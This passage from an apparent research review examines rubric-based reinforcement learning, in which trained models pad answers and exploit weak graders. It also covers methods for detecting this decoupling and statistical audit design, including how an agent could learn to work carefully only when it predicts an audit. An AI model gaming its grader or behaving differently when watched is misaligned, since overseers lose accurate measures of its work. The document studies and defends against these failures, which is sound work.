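The trained model's answers were almost three times as long, at 5,778 characters instead of 2,086. They made more claims, and more of those claims were wrong. Since the rubrics mostly rewarded what an answer contained, adding material reliably earned points.

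However, these judges had instructions to count false claims, mark down padding, and rate a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. The instructions are sensible, but they act as a second rubric aimed at the faults that training on the first one tends to produce. The judges also scored five separate qualities before giving an overall mark, so their judgments weren't holistic in the sense used here. The majority might have been smaller if the judges had simply been asked which answer was better.

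The result also depends on the questions. On HealthBench prompts, the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model in only 57% of the cases where both methods had a clear winner, and the average overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. The answers also grew less, to 1.7 times their original length.

### When easy points pay for hard ones

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a much larger loss and traces it to the weighted sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro grade it on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the HealthBench criteria written for each case. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an emergency referral is stated clearly. Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness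 fell from 54.1 to 26.0. For an 8B model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

Most of the drop in appropriateness came early. When the researchers repeated the training and saved copies along the way, appropriateness had fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 after 50 of the 300 steps. Claude's score in the dropout study was still rising at that stage. The best time to stop training evidently depends on the measure of quality used, and judged by appropriateness, it may be best not to train at all.

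The trained model wrote about four times as much as before. Its reply to the five-word prompt "My baby has a fever" ran to 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, including one that the referral shouldn't be buried in text. Its score on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, fell only from 65.2 to 62.6, so the training changed how it answered far more than it changed its medical knowledge.

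In a weighted sum, meeting a criterion adds a fixed number of points, however hard it is to meet. On the eleven-item heat pump checklist with equal weights, an agent might have a 10% chance of getting the market estimate right, and a 90% chance each of naming five competitors and giving a growth forecast. Raising any one of these chances by ten percentage points adds 0.9 points out of 100 to the expected score. The agent therefore gains as much from perfecting its list of competitors as from doubling its chance of a correct estimate, and perfecting the list is much easier.

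Now let the three items earn their combined weight only if the report meets all of them. If the chances pⱼ are independent, the gain from a small increase in the chance of meeting item i is

(group's share of total weight) × (product of the other items' chances)

Perfecting the competitor list now adds only about 0.25 points, because the estimate will probably be wrong, in which case the group scores zero. Raising the chance of a correct estimate from 10% to 20% adds 2.2 points, about nine times as much.

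As a remedy, the researchers have a model sort each rubric into two to five such groups before training, following the stages of good clinical practice. The model rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, which names something that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. The table gives the 4B medical model's results for this remedy and several of the alternatives they tried.

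| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion about staying on the question | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
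| Grouped and rewritten, with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Grouped and rewritten, plus the criterion about staying on the question | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness and did not reduce coverage. Having the grader read the whole list and give one overall score worked as well as the full remedy and is simpler to set up. Putting all the criteria into a single rewritten group also restored appropriateness, but about two thirds of the batches of answers then got identical scores, so GRPO could learn nothing from them.

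Every trained model in the table still scores lower on appropriateness than the untrained one, but the untrained model's short, cautious answers miss most of what the case-specific criteria require. A developer who cares about both measures might prefer a compromise that isn't in the table, which combined the rewritten groups with a moderate penalty for drifting away from the original model. It scored 30.5 on coverage and 48.0 on appropriateness.

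Using the rubric only to select examples did better still. The researchers fine-tuned the same model on ready-made answers, each the highest-scoring of six, and it reached 66.3 on appropriateness and about 35 on coverage. This suggests that the medical rubrics were useful as a mild filter and became harmful only when the model was trained against them for long. It doesn't prove that picking the best of six is safe, because if a stronger model wrote those answers, much of the gain may come from imitating it.

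### Where judges preferred the trained model

The same training helped in some subjects. The researchers trained separate models for medicine, science, dialogue and writing, then showed two model judges pairs of unlabelled answers without a rubric. The first two columns of figures show how often each judge preferred the untrained model, excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. The last column shows the change in a 100-point score on four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and avoiding repetition.

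| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred untrained | GPT-5.6-luna preferred untrained | Change in general score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% | −28.9 |
| Science | 1% | 90% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0% | 1% | +16.0 |

On writing tasks, both judges almost always chose the trained model, and its general score also rose, so an additive rubric doesn't necessarily make a model worse. The researchers don't know why writing is different, but they suggest the model may have worked the extra material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

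In dialogue, both judges leaned towards the trained model, one only slightly, although its general score had fallen. Most of the drop came from its redundancy score, which counts for a quarter of the general score. A judge giving one overall verdict can decide that a fuller answer is worth some repetition.

The science result is the most problematic for anyone who relies on reference judges, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna judged the same answers and reached opposite conclusions. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's judgments favored the completeness despite the added length, and GPT-5.6-luna's did not. Which judge is right depends on what the people asking the questions need, so adding a third model can't settle the disagreement.

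*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) also reports small gains from judges that did not use the rubric. The researchers added an expert-derived rubric to the reward for a system that retrieves documents to answer questions. Two judges from different model families rated every rubric-trained version above the versions without it. With three retrieved documents, the average score from one judge rose from 0.637 to 0.648.

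### Weak graders, missing criteria or additive scoring?

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to grader errors and missing criteria, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mainly to additive scoring. A mixture of all three explains the experimental results better than any one alone.

Mahmoud and colleagues provide the clearest evidence about graders, because their runs in each subject differed only in the grader. When judges rated the answers without a rubric, training with the weak grader lowered the overall rating by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, on the seven-point scale. With the strong grader, ratings fell by less than half as much, 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science, although each figure comes from a single run.

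Using a newer grader may not stop a model from learning to score higher without giving better answers. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and also with the newer GPT-5.4-mini. With both, the training score rose while a panel of three stronger models scored the answers lower. When another model deleted the content required by criteria that GPT-5.4-mini had passed, GPT-5.4-mini still gave credit for 70% of them. Fan and Yoon's remedy has the grader give each criterion three scores (whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it) and counts only the lowest. Together with several other changes, this raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, by 6 to 20 percentage points over ordinary rubric training. Known answers are better evidence than another model's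 opinion, but the other changes make it hard to say how much the three scores contributed.

A weak grader may also explain part of the collapse in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Of the physicians' criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the model to have failed, a judge from the training grader's family passed 27.5% before training and about 45% after. None of the medical controls used a stronger training grader, so it is unclear how much of the loss would have remained with one.

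The same study contains the best evidence that missing criteria matter, though that isn't its main argument. Under the ordinary weighted sum, adding one criterion about answering the question, staying in scope and suiting the person who asked recovered 8.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 8.9 from grouping the original criteria. The researchers don't count the added criterion as part of their remedy because it is very close to what the physicians' criteria measure. Leaving it out is fair when comparing methods, but a manager who notices a missing requirement should add it.

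Additive scoring still looks like a separate fault. The full grouping remedy alone recovered 10.8 points, the extra criterion alone recovered 8.2, and the two together recovered 17.1, close to their sum of 19. The combined gain would have been much smaller if both had fixed the same problem. The case is weaker in science, where training lowered the general score by 11.2 points. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered at most 3.2 of those points, while the rewritten groups recovered 7.5. Since rewriting adds failure clauses and new wording, the loss in science may have come more from the content of the criteria than from additive scoring.

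Length could still be a cause. The researchers dismiss it because halving the limit barely helped, but the shorter answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's 3,000. When a strong penalty for drifting from the original model kept answers to about 4,100 characters, appropriateness was 49.3. The researchers attribute this to the model having learned very little, which its coverage of 28.4 supports. Training with a limit near the untrained model's average length would be a better test.

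Developers can train an agent on the heat pump checklist before this dispute is settled, because the remedies don't conflict. They can use the best grader their budget allows, require an accurate market estimate for a passing grade, and include criteria against padding and unsupported figures.

### What human experts have found

No physician rated the trained models' answers in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, by Yang and colleagues, or in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, but models judged whether the answers met them. When the researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on HealthBench's physician labels, it did nearly as well as the average physician, with a balanced F1 (a measure of accuracy that gives passes and failures equal weight) of 0.62 against 0.65. The gap was widest on complex responses, where it scored 0.45 against the physicians'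 0.57. Appropriateness fell by 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, 19 with GPT-5.6-luna and 8 with Doubao-lite, which comes from the same family as the training grader. Because appropriateness fell with all three judges but by such different amounts, the exact size of the drop is unreliable.

The trained models were also small (1.7 to 32 billion parameters), and most of the tests asked for a single written answer. An agent that works for hours with files and tools has more ways to do a task well or to game a checklist. The training runs in BankerToolBench involved this kind of work, but no banker rated the results before and after training.

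The best expert evidence on rubric training comes from *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025). They trained a 30B model to write research plans, using rubrics that another model had extracted from published papers and a frozen copy of the original model as the grader. For 100 research goals, 25 machine learning experts compared plans from the trained and original models. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes allotted per judgment. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. On average, they rated its plans 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's plans.

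The experts also found drawbacks in the trained model's plans, which they judged more feasible in only 36% of comparisons and clearer in only 44%. During training, the grader had scored the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, scored them as decreasingly efficient. The experts' judgments confirmed that the stronger model's falling scores had pointed to a real problem. Reference judges were much less reliable on single plans, where the majority verdict of three leading models matched the experts' with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.30.

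These results are consistent with the studies that found a decline, because Goel and colleagues took steps to avoid one. They penalised plans over 750 words after plans grew much longer in early experiments. They also chose the version of the model from step 100, before the training grader's scores began to diverge from Claude's around step 120. The experts therefore never judged plans from an over-trained model. The paper's main text doesn't mention blinding, so the experts may have known which model wrote each plan.

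Clinicians' preference was even clearer in *ResidencyRL* (2026), which compared Gemini 3.5 Flash with a model trained in simulated clinical environments. In 97 blind side-by-side comparisons, they preferred the trained model 87.6% of the time and the original 10.3%. An automated grader also scored the trained model higher on rubrics, so scores and expert preference rose together. This is encouraging because the model is much more capable than the ones that declined, and its training covered multi-turn conversations. But one comparison at the end of training can't show whether preference had peaked earlier.

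*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) comes closer to agent work. In a blind test, three evaluators compared each of 30 pairs of research reports and preferred those from the rubric-trained agent. The other reports came from another trained agent, so the comparison doesn't show how the training affected quality.

None of these studies had blinded experts rate the same model before training, at its apparent peak and well past it. That comparison would show whether the decline is real or only reflects the reference judges' preferences. If experts preferred the final version to the one from the peak, the judges would be wrong, and stopping early would forgo useful training. If the experts were people who use such answers, the comparison could also settle the disagreement over science. With 100 independent comparisons, a 70% preference would have a margin of error of about 9 points, small enough to detect reversals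 as large as those reported for medicine.

Experts will notice that some answers are four times as long as others, but they don't need to know whether the long or the short ones came from training. For the heat pump reports, the manager could have experts read 40 from each of the three versions, covering the same markets in each version. At the $86 per reading estimated from GDPval, this would cost about $10,300.

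## Can decoupling be detected without new expert ratings?

Few companies will pay experts to read 40 reports after every update to an agent. Cheaper checks can show that a rubric rewards the wrong things, or that an agent in training has begun to exploit its grader. These checks need only the rubric, some edited outputs or a second model, and a developer can run the cheapest before training starts.

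### Counting what a rubric rewards

The simplest check is to sort the rubric's items by what the grader has to look for, then add up the weights in each group. The table breaks down Mahmoud and colleagues' count of 90.2% for the presence of content and 8.6% for correctness or avoidance. It also shows the share of available credit that the medical model's answers earned before and after training with the stronger grader.

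| What the item checks | Share of weight | Credit before training | Credit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement appears | 49.4% | 21% | 34% |
| A list of things appears | 17.9% | 28% | 46% |
| Style and format | 11.3% | 54% | 60% |
| A safety disclaimer appears | 8.4% | 26% | 60% |
| A topic is mentioned | 3.3% | 35% | 58% |
| Something unwanted is absent | 5.0% | 59% | 53% |
| The claims are true | 3.6% | 36% | 39% |

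Credit for safety disclaimers rose most, and a response can earn it with a stock sentence about seeing a doctor. Results got worse only on the checks for unwanted content.

The heat pump checklist is even more lopsided, because all ten items ask for content. Adding the eleventh item, on the accuracy of the market estimate, makes the split 91% content and 9% accuracy, almost the same as in the medical rubrics.

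A lopsided count is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't predict what training will do. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the writing rubrics had only positively weighted items, roughly 30 per request, and training improved the writing. The science rubrics included penalties, yet the general quality score for science fell. Rewording can also change the count without changing what the rubric rewards. For example, "Names the five largest competitors" is a check for presence, while "leaves out none of the five largest competitors" looks like a check for avoidance.

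### Editing an output and scoring it again

An edit test measures which features of an output raise its score. The tester changes one thing in the output, has the grader score it again, and compares the change in score with the change in quality.

In the medical edits from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* described earlier, naming an extra item raised the score by 7.3 points, and deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9. Rewording raised it by 1.1, so the deletion scored about 2 points lower than a harmless edit. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test barely changed the score (+0.3) because no criterion ruled it out. The deletion had a small effect partly because the list of criteria is long. With 30 criteria of equal weight, each is worth 3.3 points, so an answer can't lose much by failing the most important one.

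Anyone can try this on their own checklist. Suppose a heat pump report scores 80% on the ten-item version because it lacks a price range and a list of risks. A careful grader would score the edited copies like this:

| Edit | Effect on the report's usefulness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reword two paragraphs | None | 80% |
| Add "The main risks are regulation, competition and supply" | Almost none | 90% |
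| Delete the description of sales channels | Moderate loss | 70% |
| Multiply the market estimate by five | Could ruin the investment | 80% |
| Reverse the recommendation so that it contradicts the figures | Could ruin the investment | 80% |

Adding one empty sentence raises the score by ten points, and the two worst errors don't lower it at all. If the manager makes the accuracy of the estimate a gate, the wrong estimate will reduce the score to zero, but the reversed recommendation still won't lower it. Running the same edits on the revised checklist would reveal this. Model graders are also inconsistent, so it is better to edit about twenty reports and compare every edit with the rewording, which shows how much the score varies when the content stays the same.

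Edit tests are only a rough guide to what training will do. The same study tried two of them in four subjects:

| Subject | Gain from naming an item | Gain from adding unrequested detail | Change in general score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |

The edit that named an item gained the most points in medicine, where training did the most damage, but none in science, where the general score also fell. A developer who relied on this edit would have missed the decline in science. The edit that added correct but unrequested detail gained points in every subject, including writing, where training helped, so relying on it would have raised a false alarm about writing.

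Edits also test only for faults that someone has thought of. A broader method is to have a model search for an answer that meets every criterion but is still clearly bad, which automates the test Sadler proposed for lists of criteria. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rubric that checks only whether an answer names the capital of France, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks.

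Their system alternates such attacks with repairs to the rubric, for up to seven rounds. They tested it on nine sets of paired answers, with one answer in each pair known to be better. The better answer scored higher under the repaired rubrics 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% under rubrics that a model wrote in one go. When the system wrote trial answers without trying to exploit the rubric, the figure was 72.8%, so much of the gain came from the deliberate attacks. However, a model also decides whether each attack is a bad answer, so faults it can't recognise stay in the rubric. Failing to find a successful attack is also weak evidence that the rubric is sound, since training tries far more answers than seven rounds of attacks do.

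### Comparing the training grader with a reference judge

Once training starts, the developer can have a reference judge grade some of the same answers as the training grader. In their dropout experiments, Yang and colleagues tracked the overclaim fraction, the share of all criteria that the training grader passes and the reference judge rejects. Underclaim is the opposite disagreement, and together they account for the whole gap:

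training grader's pass rate − reference judge's pass rate = overclaim − underclaim

After the 8B model had 600 steps of medical training without dropout, GPT-4o-mini passed its answers on 87.7% of criteria and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed them on 48.7%. GPT-4o-mini passed answers that Claude failed on 41.5% of criteria (overclaim), and the reverse happened on 2.5% (underclaim). Careless but unbiased grading would have produced far more underclaim.

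The overclaim fraction includes mistakes that the grader was already making before training. To isolate recent ones, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 steps at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit. They calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that every reference judge rejects / weight of all new credits

| Subject | Weak training grader | Strong training grader |
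|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A rising exploitation rate can also mean that real progress has slowed. Suppose an agent gains 60 deserved and 40 undeserved credits early in training, then 20 deserved and 40 undeserved credits later. The rate rises from 40% to 67%, although the grader gives no more undeserved credits than before. Slower progress probably doesn't explain the whole rise in medicine, because the model trained with the strong grader also levelled off on HealthBench and its exploitation rate stayed flat. Still, developers should report the number of undeserved credits beside the rate.

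### The self-internalisation gap

Running three reference judges at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a measure that needs no judge, which they call the self-internalisation gap. The developer shows the model the rubric and has it write ten answers to each of 300 requests. The model's own probabilities then show how likely it was to write each answer with the rubric in view, and how likely it would have been without it:

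gap = average of [log p(answer | request) − log p(answer | request and rubric)] per token

A token is a word or part of one. If an answer's log-probability averages −0.8 per token without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 1.35 times as likely with the rubric.

The gap approaches zero as the model learns to write what the rubric requires without seeing it. If training then teaches the model tricks that only a weak grader credits, its usual answers may become less like those it writes when it can read the rubric, and the gap widens again.

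In each of the four main training runs, the gap correlated with the reference judges' score at 0.91 to 0.97. Any two curves that rise and then level off will correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In medical training with the weak grader, the gap was smallest at the step where the reference score peaked for the 7B and 14B models, and 75 steps before that peak for the 32B model. The training grader's own score peaked much later.

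A developer can therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training, but only for quality as the rubric defines it. With the strong grader, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers. Calculating the gap also requires the model's token probabilities, which companies that buy access to a commercial agent often can't get.

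### Reading the training logs

Another option is to look directly for ways a model exploits its grader. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a grader, such as a bonus for self-praising answers, so they could estimate when a model began exploiting each one. An AI agent then searched the training logs for signs of this. The logs contained the requests, answers, scores and rubrics, but nothing that identified the bonus.

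The best version of this agent detected the exploitation in all six runs and dated its start to within 20 steps on average. A self-praising answer can look harmless without earlier ones for comparison, and simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six runs.

Exploitation occurred in all six runs, so they don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one planted bias, while a real grader may have many. The models took between 68 and 478 steps to start exploiting the bias, so a log with no sign of exploitation early in training is weak evidence that none will appear later.

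### When the reference judge's errors change

A reference judge can also be wrong, but a constant bias can't make its score fall while the training score rises, and Yang and colleagues rely on this. A widening gap alone is weaker evidence of decoupling. Suppose the training grader passes 95% of the criteria that answers meet and 10% of those they don't, while a stricter reference judge passes 70% and 0%. If the answers improve from meeting 30% of criteria to meeting 50%, the training score rises from 35.5% to 52.5% and the reference score from 21% to 35%. The gap grows from 14.5 to 17.5 points even though the answers are better and the graders' error rates haven't changed.

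The argument fails completely if the judge's errors change with the outputs, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose training makes the heat pump reports longer without changing their quality, and the reference judge underrates long reports. Its bias might go from −2 to −12, which would lower its score by 10 points. The opposite case is more dangerous. If both graders overrate confident wording, their scores can rise together while the work gets worse, and comparing them won't reveal the problem.

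Judges' errors do change in practice. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, three judges recorded falls in appropriateness after medical training that ranged from 8 to 28 points. If each judge's bias had stayed constant, all three would have recorded the same fall.

The same thing can happen without any training on the judge's score. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), three model judges assessed code patches from 35 agents on 250 real issues, with the projects' tests as the reference. The judges accepted a larger share of the failed patches when the agent was more capable. A follow-up with eight versions of another agent found the same pattern, with an average rank correlation of 0.94. Tests are an imperfect reference, but METR's maintainers found almost no acceptable patches among those that failed, so most of these acceptances were probably mistakes.

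Correcting the judge with old expert ratings can make the problem worse. Suppose half of the old agent's heat pump reports are good, and the judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, or 55% overall. The new agent is no better, but its bad reports are more convincing and the judge accepts 40% of them, which raises overall acceptance to 65%. The standard correction with the old error rates gives

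estimated share of good reports = (0.65 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 64%

The true share is still 50%, so the correction increases the false gain from 10 points to 14. On Li's coding data, this kind of correction raised the error in comparing versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points, partly because it also magnifies random noise. Rescoring an old anchor set wouldn't reveal the problem, because none of its reports come from the new agent.

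Even before outputs change, a reference judge may be no better than the grader it is meant to check. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their graders' verdicts on individual criteria with those of medical and science experts, using macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives passes and fails equal weight. The reference panel's unanimous verdicts scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science. The strong training grader scored 80.2 and 80.1, and the weak one scored 76.3 and 74.5. Because the panel matched the experts barely better than the strong grader did, some of the exploitation measured in the strong grader's training runs may be the panel's own error. The experts had graded answers from GPT-4 models, which may not resemble the long answers that training produced.

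### What an alarm can settle

Imperfect checks are still worth running because an alarm is easy to investigate. If the overclaim fraction jumps, an analyst can read ten of the disputed items and see whether the reports meet them. This takes perhaps an hour, and if the problem is real, the team can stop a training run before it wastes weeks or produces a worse agent.

The absence of an alarm is much harder to interpret. Suppose the new heat pump agent has started relying on subsidy rules that expired last year. The checklist requires a summary of the rules, and every report has one. Both graders pass the summary because neither knows that the rules have changed, and the self-internalisation gap is still shrinking. The board gets bad advice without any of the checks raising an alarm.

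To certify the checklist, the manager needs evidence about the quality of the current agent's work. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a method for calibrating model judges, includes a direct test. The manager uses old expert ratings to predict a report's rating from its score, then checks whether the predictions are right on average for the new agent:

average of (expert rating − predicted rating) = 0

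If the average is clearly different from zero, the old relation no longer holds, and the method requires evaluators to either recalibrate or make no claim about the level of quality. An average near zero is encouraging, though overrated reports can cancel out underrated ones. The formula uses expert ratings of the new agent's reports, so the test can't run on old ratings alone.

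## How many outputs should experts audit, and when should a criterion be dropped?

To find out whether an acceptance criterion still works for the current agent, a company needs experts to read some of that agent's work. The company scores the outputs against the criterion, then uses a known random rule to pick an audit sample for the experts. The precision of the resulting estimate depends mainly on the number of outputs in the sample, not their share of the total. A random sample of 50 reports gives about as precise an estimate for a pool of 50,000 as for a pool of 1,000.

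How outputs are chosen for audit also matters more than the share audited. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates from Anthropic's reporting that people review at most about 0.0001% of the activity of the company's AI agents. That is still about 50 transcripts a week, or 2,600 a year, which would be a large sample if they were chosen at random. But the reviewers only read transcripts that AI monitors have already flagged, so they can't tell from these reviews how much the monitors miss.

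### Random, stratified and risk-weighted samples

In a simple random sample, every output has the same chance of an audit. A stratified sample divides the outputs into groups and draws from each group separately. Suppose the checklist passes 700 heat pump reports and fails 300. Experts read 50 from each group and find 35 good reports among the passes and 5 among the fails. The raw share of good reports is 40%, but weighting each group by its real size gives

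0.7 × 35/50 + 0.3 × 5/50 = 52%

The standard error is 4.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 61%. The most precise way to split the same 100 audits is in proportion to W√(p(1 − p)), where W is each group's share of the work and p is the share of its reports that are good. Here that means auditing 78 passes and 22 fails, which lowers the standard error to 4.1 points. The manager won't know p beforehand but can estimate it roughly from the last audit.

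Auditing only the passes would have shown the manager that 30% of them were bad, but not that roughly 30 of the fails were good, so the manager couldn't have told whether passing made any difference. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) works through a similar case, in which AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers at a hypothetical venue and experts accept 120 of them. From those numbers alone, the screen could have found anywhere from 13% to all of the acceptable papers. Auditing 192 of the other 800 papers would estimate the share of them that are acceptable to within 5 percentage points. METR needed its 31 rejected patches for the same reason.

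A risk-weighted sample is more likely to include outputs that seem more likely to be faulty or would do more harm if they were. Suppose two graders disagree about 100 of 1,000 accepted reports. Experts read 50 of those and find 20 bad ones, then read 45 of the other 900 and find 2. Weighting each audited report by one over its chance of selection gives an estimate of 20 × 2 + 2 × 20 = 80 bad reports, or 8% of the total, although 23% of the audited reports were bad.

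Half of that estimate comes from two reports. If experts had found only one, the estimate would have dropped to 6%. Someone who only wants to catch bad reports should read the disputed ones first. But to estimate the overall rate most precisely, about 75 of the 95 readings would go to ordinary reports, because there are so many more of those. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) handles a similar conflict by letting auditors choose most of their cases but keeping a portion random or stratified, so that they can track trends.

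A program can also adjust each output's chance of being audited as ratings come in. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) are more likely to send an output to a person when the human label is harder to predict, but they never let any output's chance fall below a fixed minimum. On a set of chatbot comparisons, their method needed about 870 human labels to narrow an interval to 10 percentage points, compared with 1,100 for the best alternative. The minimum is essential because an output with no chance of an audit can't enter the estimate, and one with a chance of 1 in 1,000 would count as a thousand outputs if picked.

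### Why the agent shouldn't be able to predict an audit

Weighting can't correct for an agent that works differently when it expects an audit. Suppose the company always audits the first 10% of each month's reports. If 2% of those are bad but 20% of the rest are, the audited fault rate will be 2% when the true rate is about 18%. This can happen without the agent planning it. If the audits affect its training, the agent can learn to work more carefully whenever a task has features that make an audit likely.

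The company should draw the sample after the agent has delivered its work, using random numbers that the agent can't access. Audited tasks should have the same prompts, tools and deadlines as all the others. The company should keep the list of audited reports out of folders and logs that the agent can read, and away from staff who might tidy up a report before the expert sees it. Rules that audit riskier reports more often are harder to hide, since an agent in training could learn that short reports rarely get audited. A minimum chance of audit for every report limits the damage, and the company can raise it if the rarely audited group looks suspiciously large.

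### How many readings are enough?

If 5% of accepted reports were faulty, the chance that experts would find no fault in n of them would be 0.95ⁿ. For 59 reports, that chance is 4.8%, so finding no fault in 59 gives 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all accepted reports are faulty. At the $86 per reading estimated from GDPval, reading 59 reports would cost about $5,100. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 1% are faulty requires experts to read 299 reports and find no fault.

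This test is hard to pass even for a good agent. If 2% of its accepted reports are faulty, 59 readings will turn up no faults only 30% of the time. The manager can plan to tolerate one fault, but then needs 93 readings for the same confidence. The manager has to choose before the audit, because adding 34 readings only after finding a fault gives a bad agent a second chance to pass. The 5% covers only the faults that experts notice. If they notice four out of five, the real rate could be just over 6%.

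Detecting a change takes more readings than checking a level, since both periods are uncertain. For a correlation r, statisticians first convert it to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a nearly constant standard error of 1/√(n − 3). To have an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% level, each period needs

n = 3 + 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84)/(z₁ − z₂)]²

Detecting a fall in correlation from 0.7 (z = 0.867) to 0.5 (z = 0.549) takes about 160 outputs per period, and detecting a fall from 0.7 to 0.6 takes about 520. Detecting a rise in the false acceptance rate from 20% to 30% takes about 290 accepted outputs per period. An audit of 40 reports can therefore miss serious decoupling, and a finding of "no significant change" from one means little without its confidence interval.

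### Prediction-powered inference

The checklist has already scored every report, including those no expert will read. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to use such scores without trusting them. With Y for the expert rating and f for the checklist score, the average rating splits into two parts:

average of Y = average of f + average of (Y − f)

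The first part is cheap to measure on N unaudited reports. The second needs only the n audited ones, so the estimate is

(1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

Suppose 1,000 unaudited reports have an average checklist score of 82. Another 100, picked at random for audit, average 80 on the checklist and 61 from the experts. The estimated average expert rating for all the work is 82 + (61 − 80) = 63. This is two points above the experts' average of 61 because the audited reports happened to score two points lower on the checklist than the rest. Including the audited reports in the first average makes little difference when the number of unaudited reports, N, is much larger than the number audited, n.

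The checklist can be badly biased without biasing this estimate. If padding adds 15 points to every checklist score, the first average rises by 15 and the second falls by 15, so the changes cancel. The method does need a random audit, or one where each output's chance of selection is known and the results are weighted to match.

The two averages come from separate reports, so their variances add:

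variance = σ_f²/N + σ_d²/n

where d is the difference Y − f, and

σ_d² = σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_Yσ_f

If scores and ratings both have a standard deviation of 20 and their correlation ρ is 0.7, σ_d² is 240. The variance of the estimate is then 0.4 + 2.4 = 2.8, and the standard error is 1.7 points, compared with 2.0 from 100 expert ratings alone. At a correlation of 0.5, σ_d² is 400, the same as the variance of the ratings, so the scores no longer help. At lower correlations, using them makes the estimate worse.

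Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by multiplying the scores by a weight λ, which the audit data determine. When N is large, the best λ is close to the slope of the line that predicts ratings from scores, so it shrinks towards zero as that slope flattens. With the best λ, the variance is

(σ_Y²/n) × [1 − ρ²N/(n + N)]

The table shows how many expert ratings would be as precise on their own as 100 ratings combined with 1,000 checklist scores.

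| Correlation between scores and ratings | Without the weight | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 333 | 379 |
| 0.7 | 143 | 180 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 129 |
| 0.3 | 67 | 109 |
| 0 | 48 | 100 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that using the checklist scores reduces the number of expert ratings needed by a fraction of about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the scores and the ratings. At a correlation of 0.7, about 51 ratings give the same precision as 100 ratings without the scores. At 0.3, it takes about 91. A manager who plans an audit using last year's correlation of 0.7 will therefore collect too few ratings if the checklist has become less predictive and the correlation is now 0.3. The estimate would still be unbiased, but its interval would be wider than planned.

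Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that survey statisticians have had the basic method since 1976. The stratified example uses a closely related method. In that example, passing the checklist had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' verdicts. 0.55² is 0.30, so sampling passes and fails in proportion to their numbers would require about 30% fewer readings than a simple random sample.

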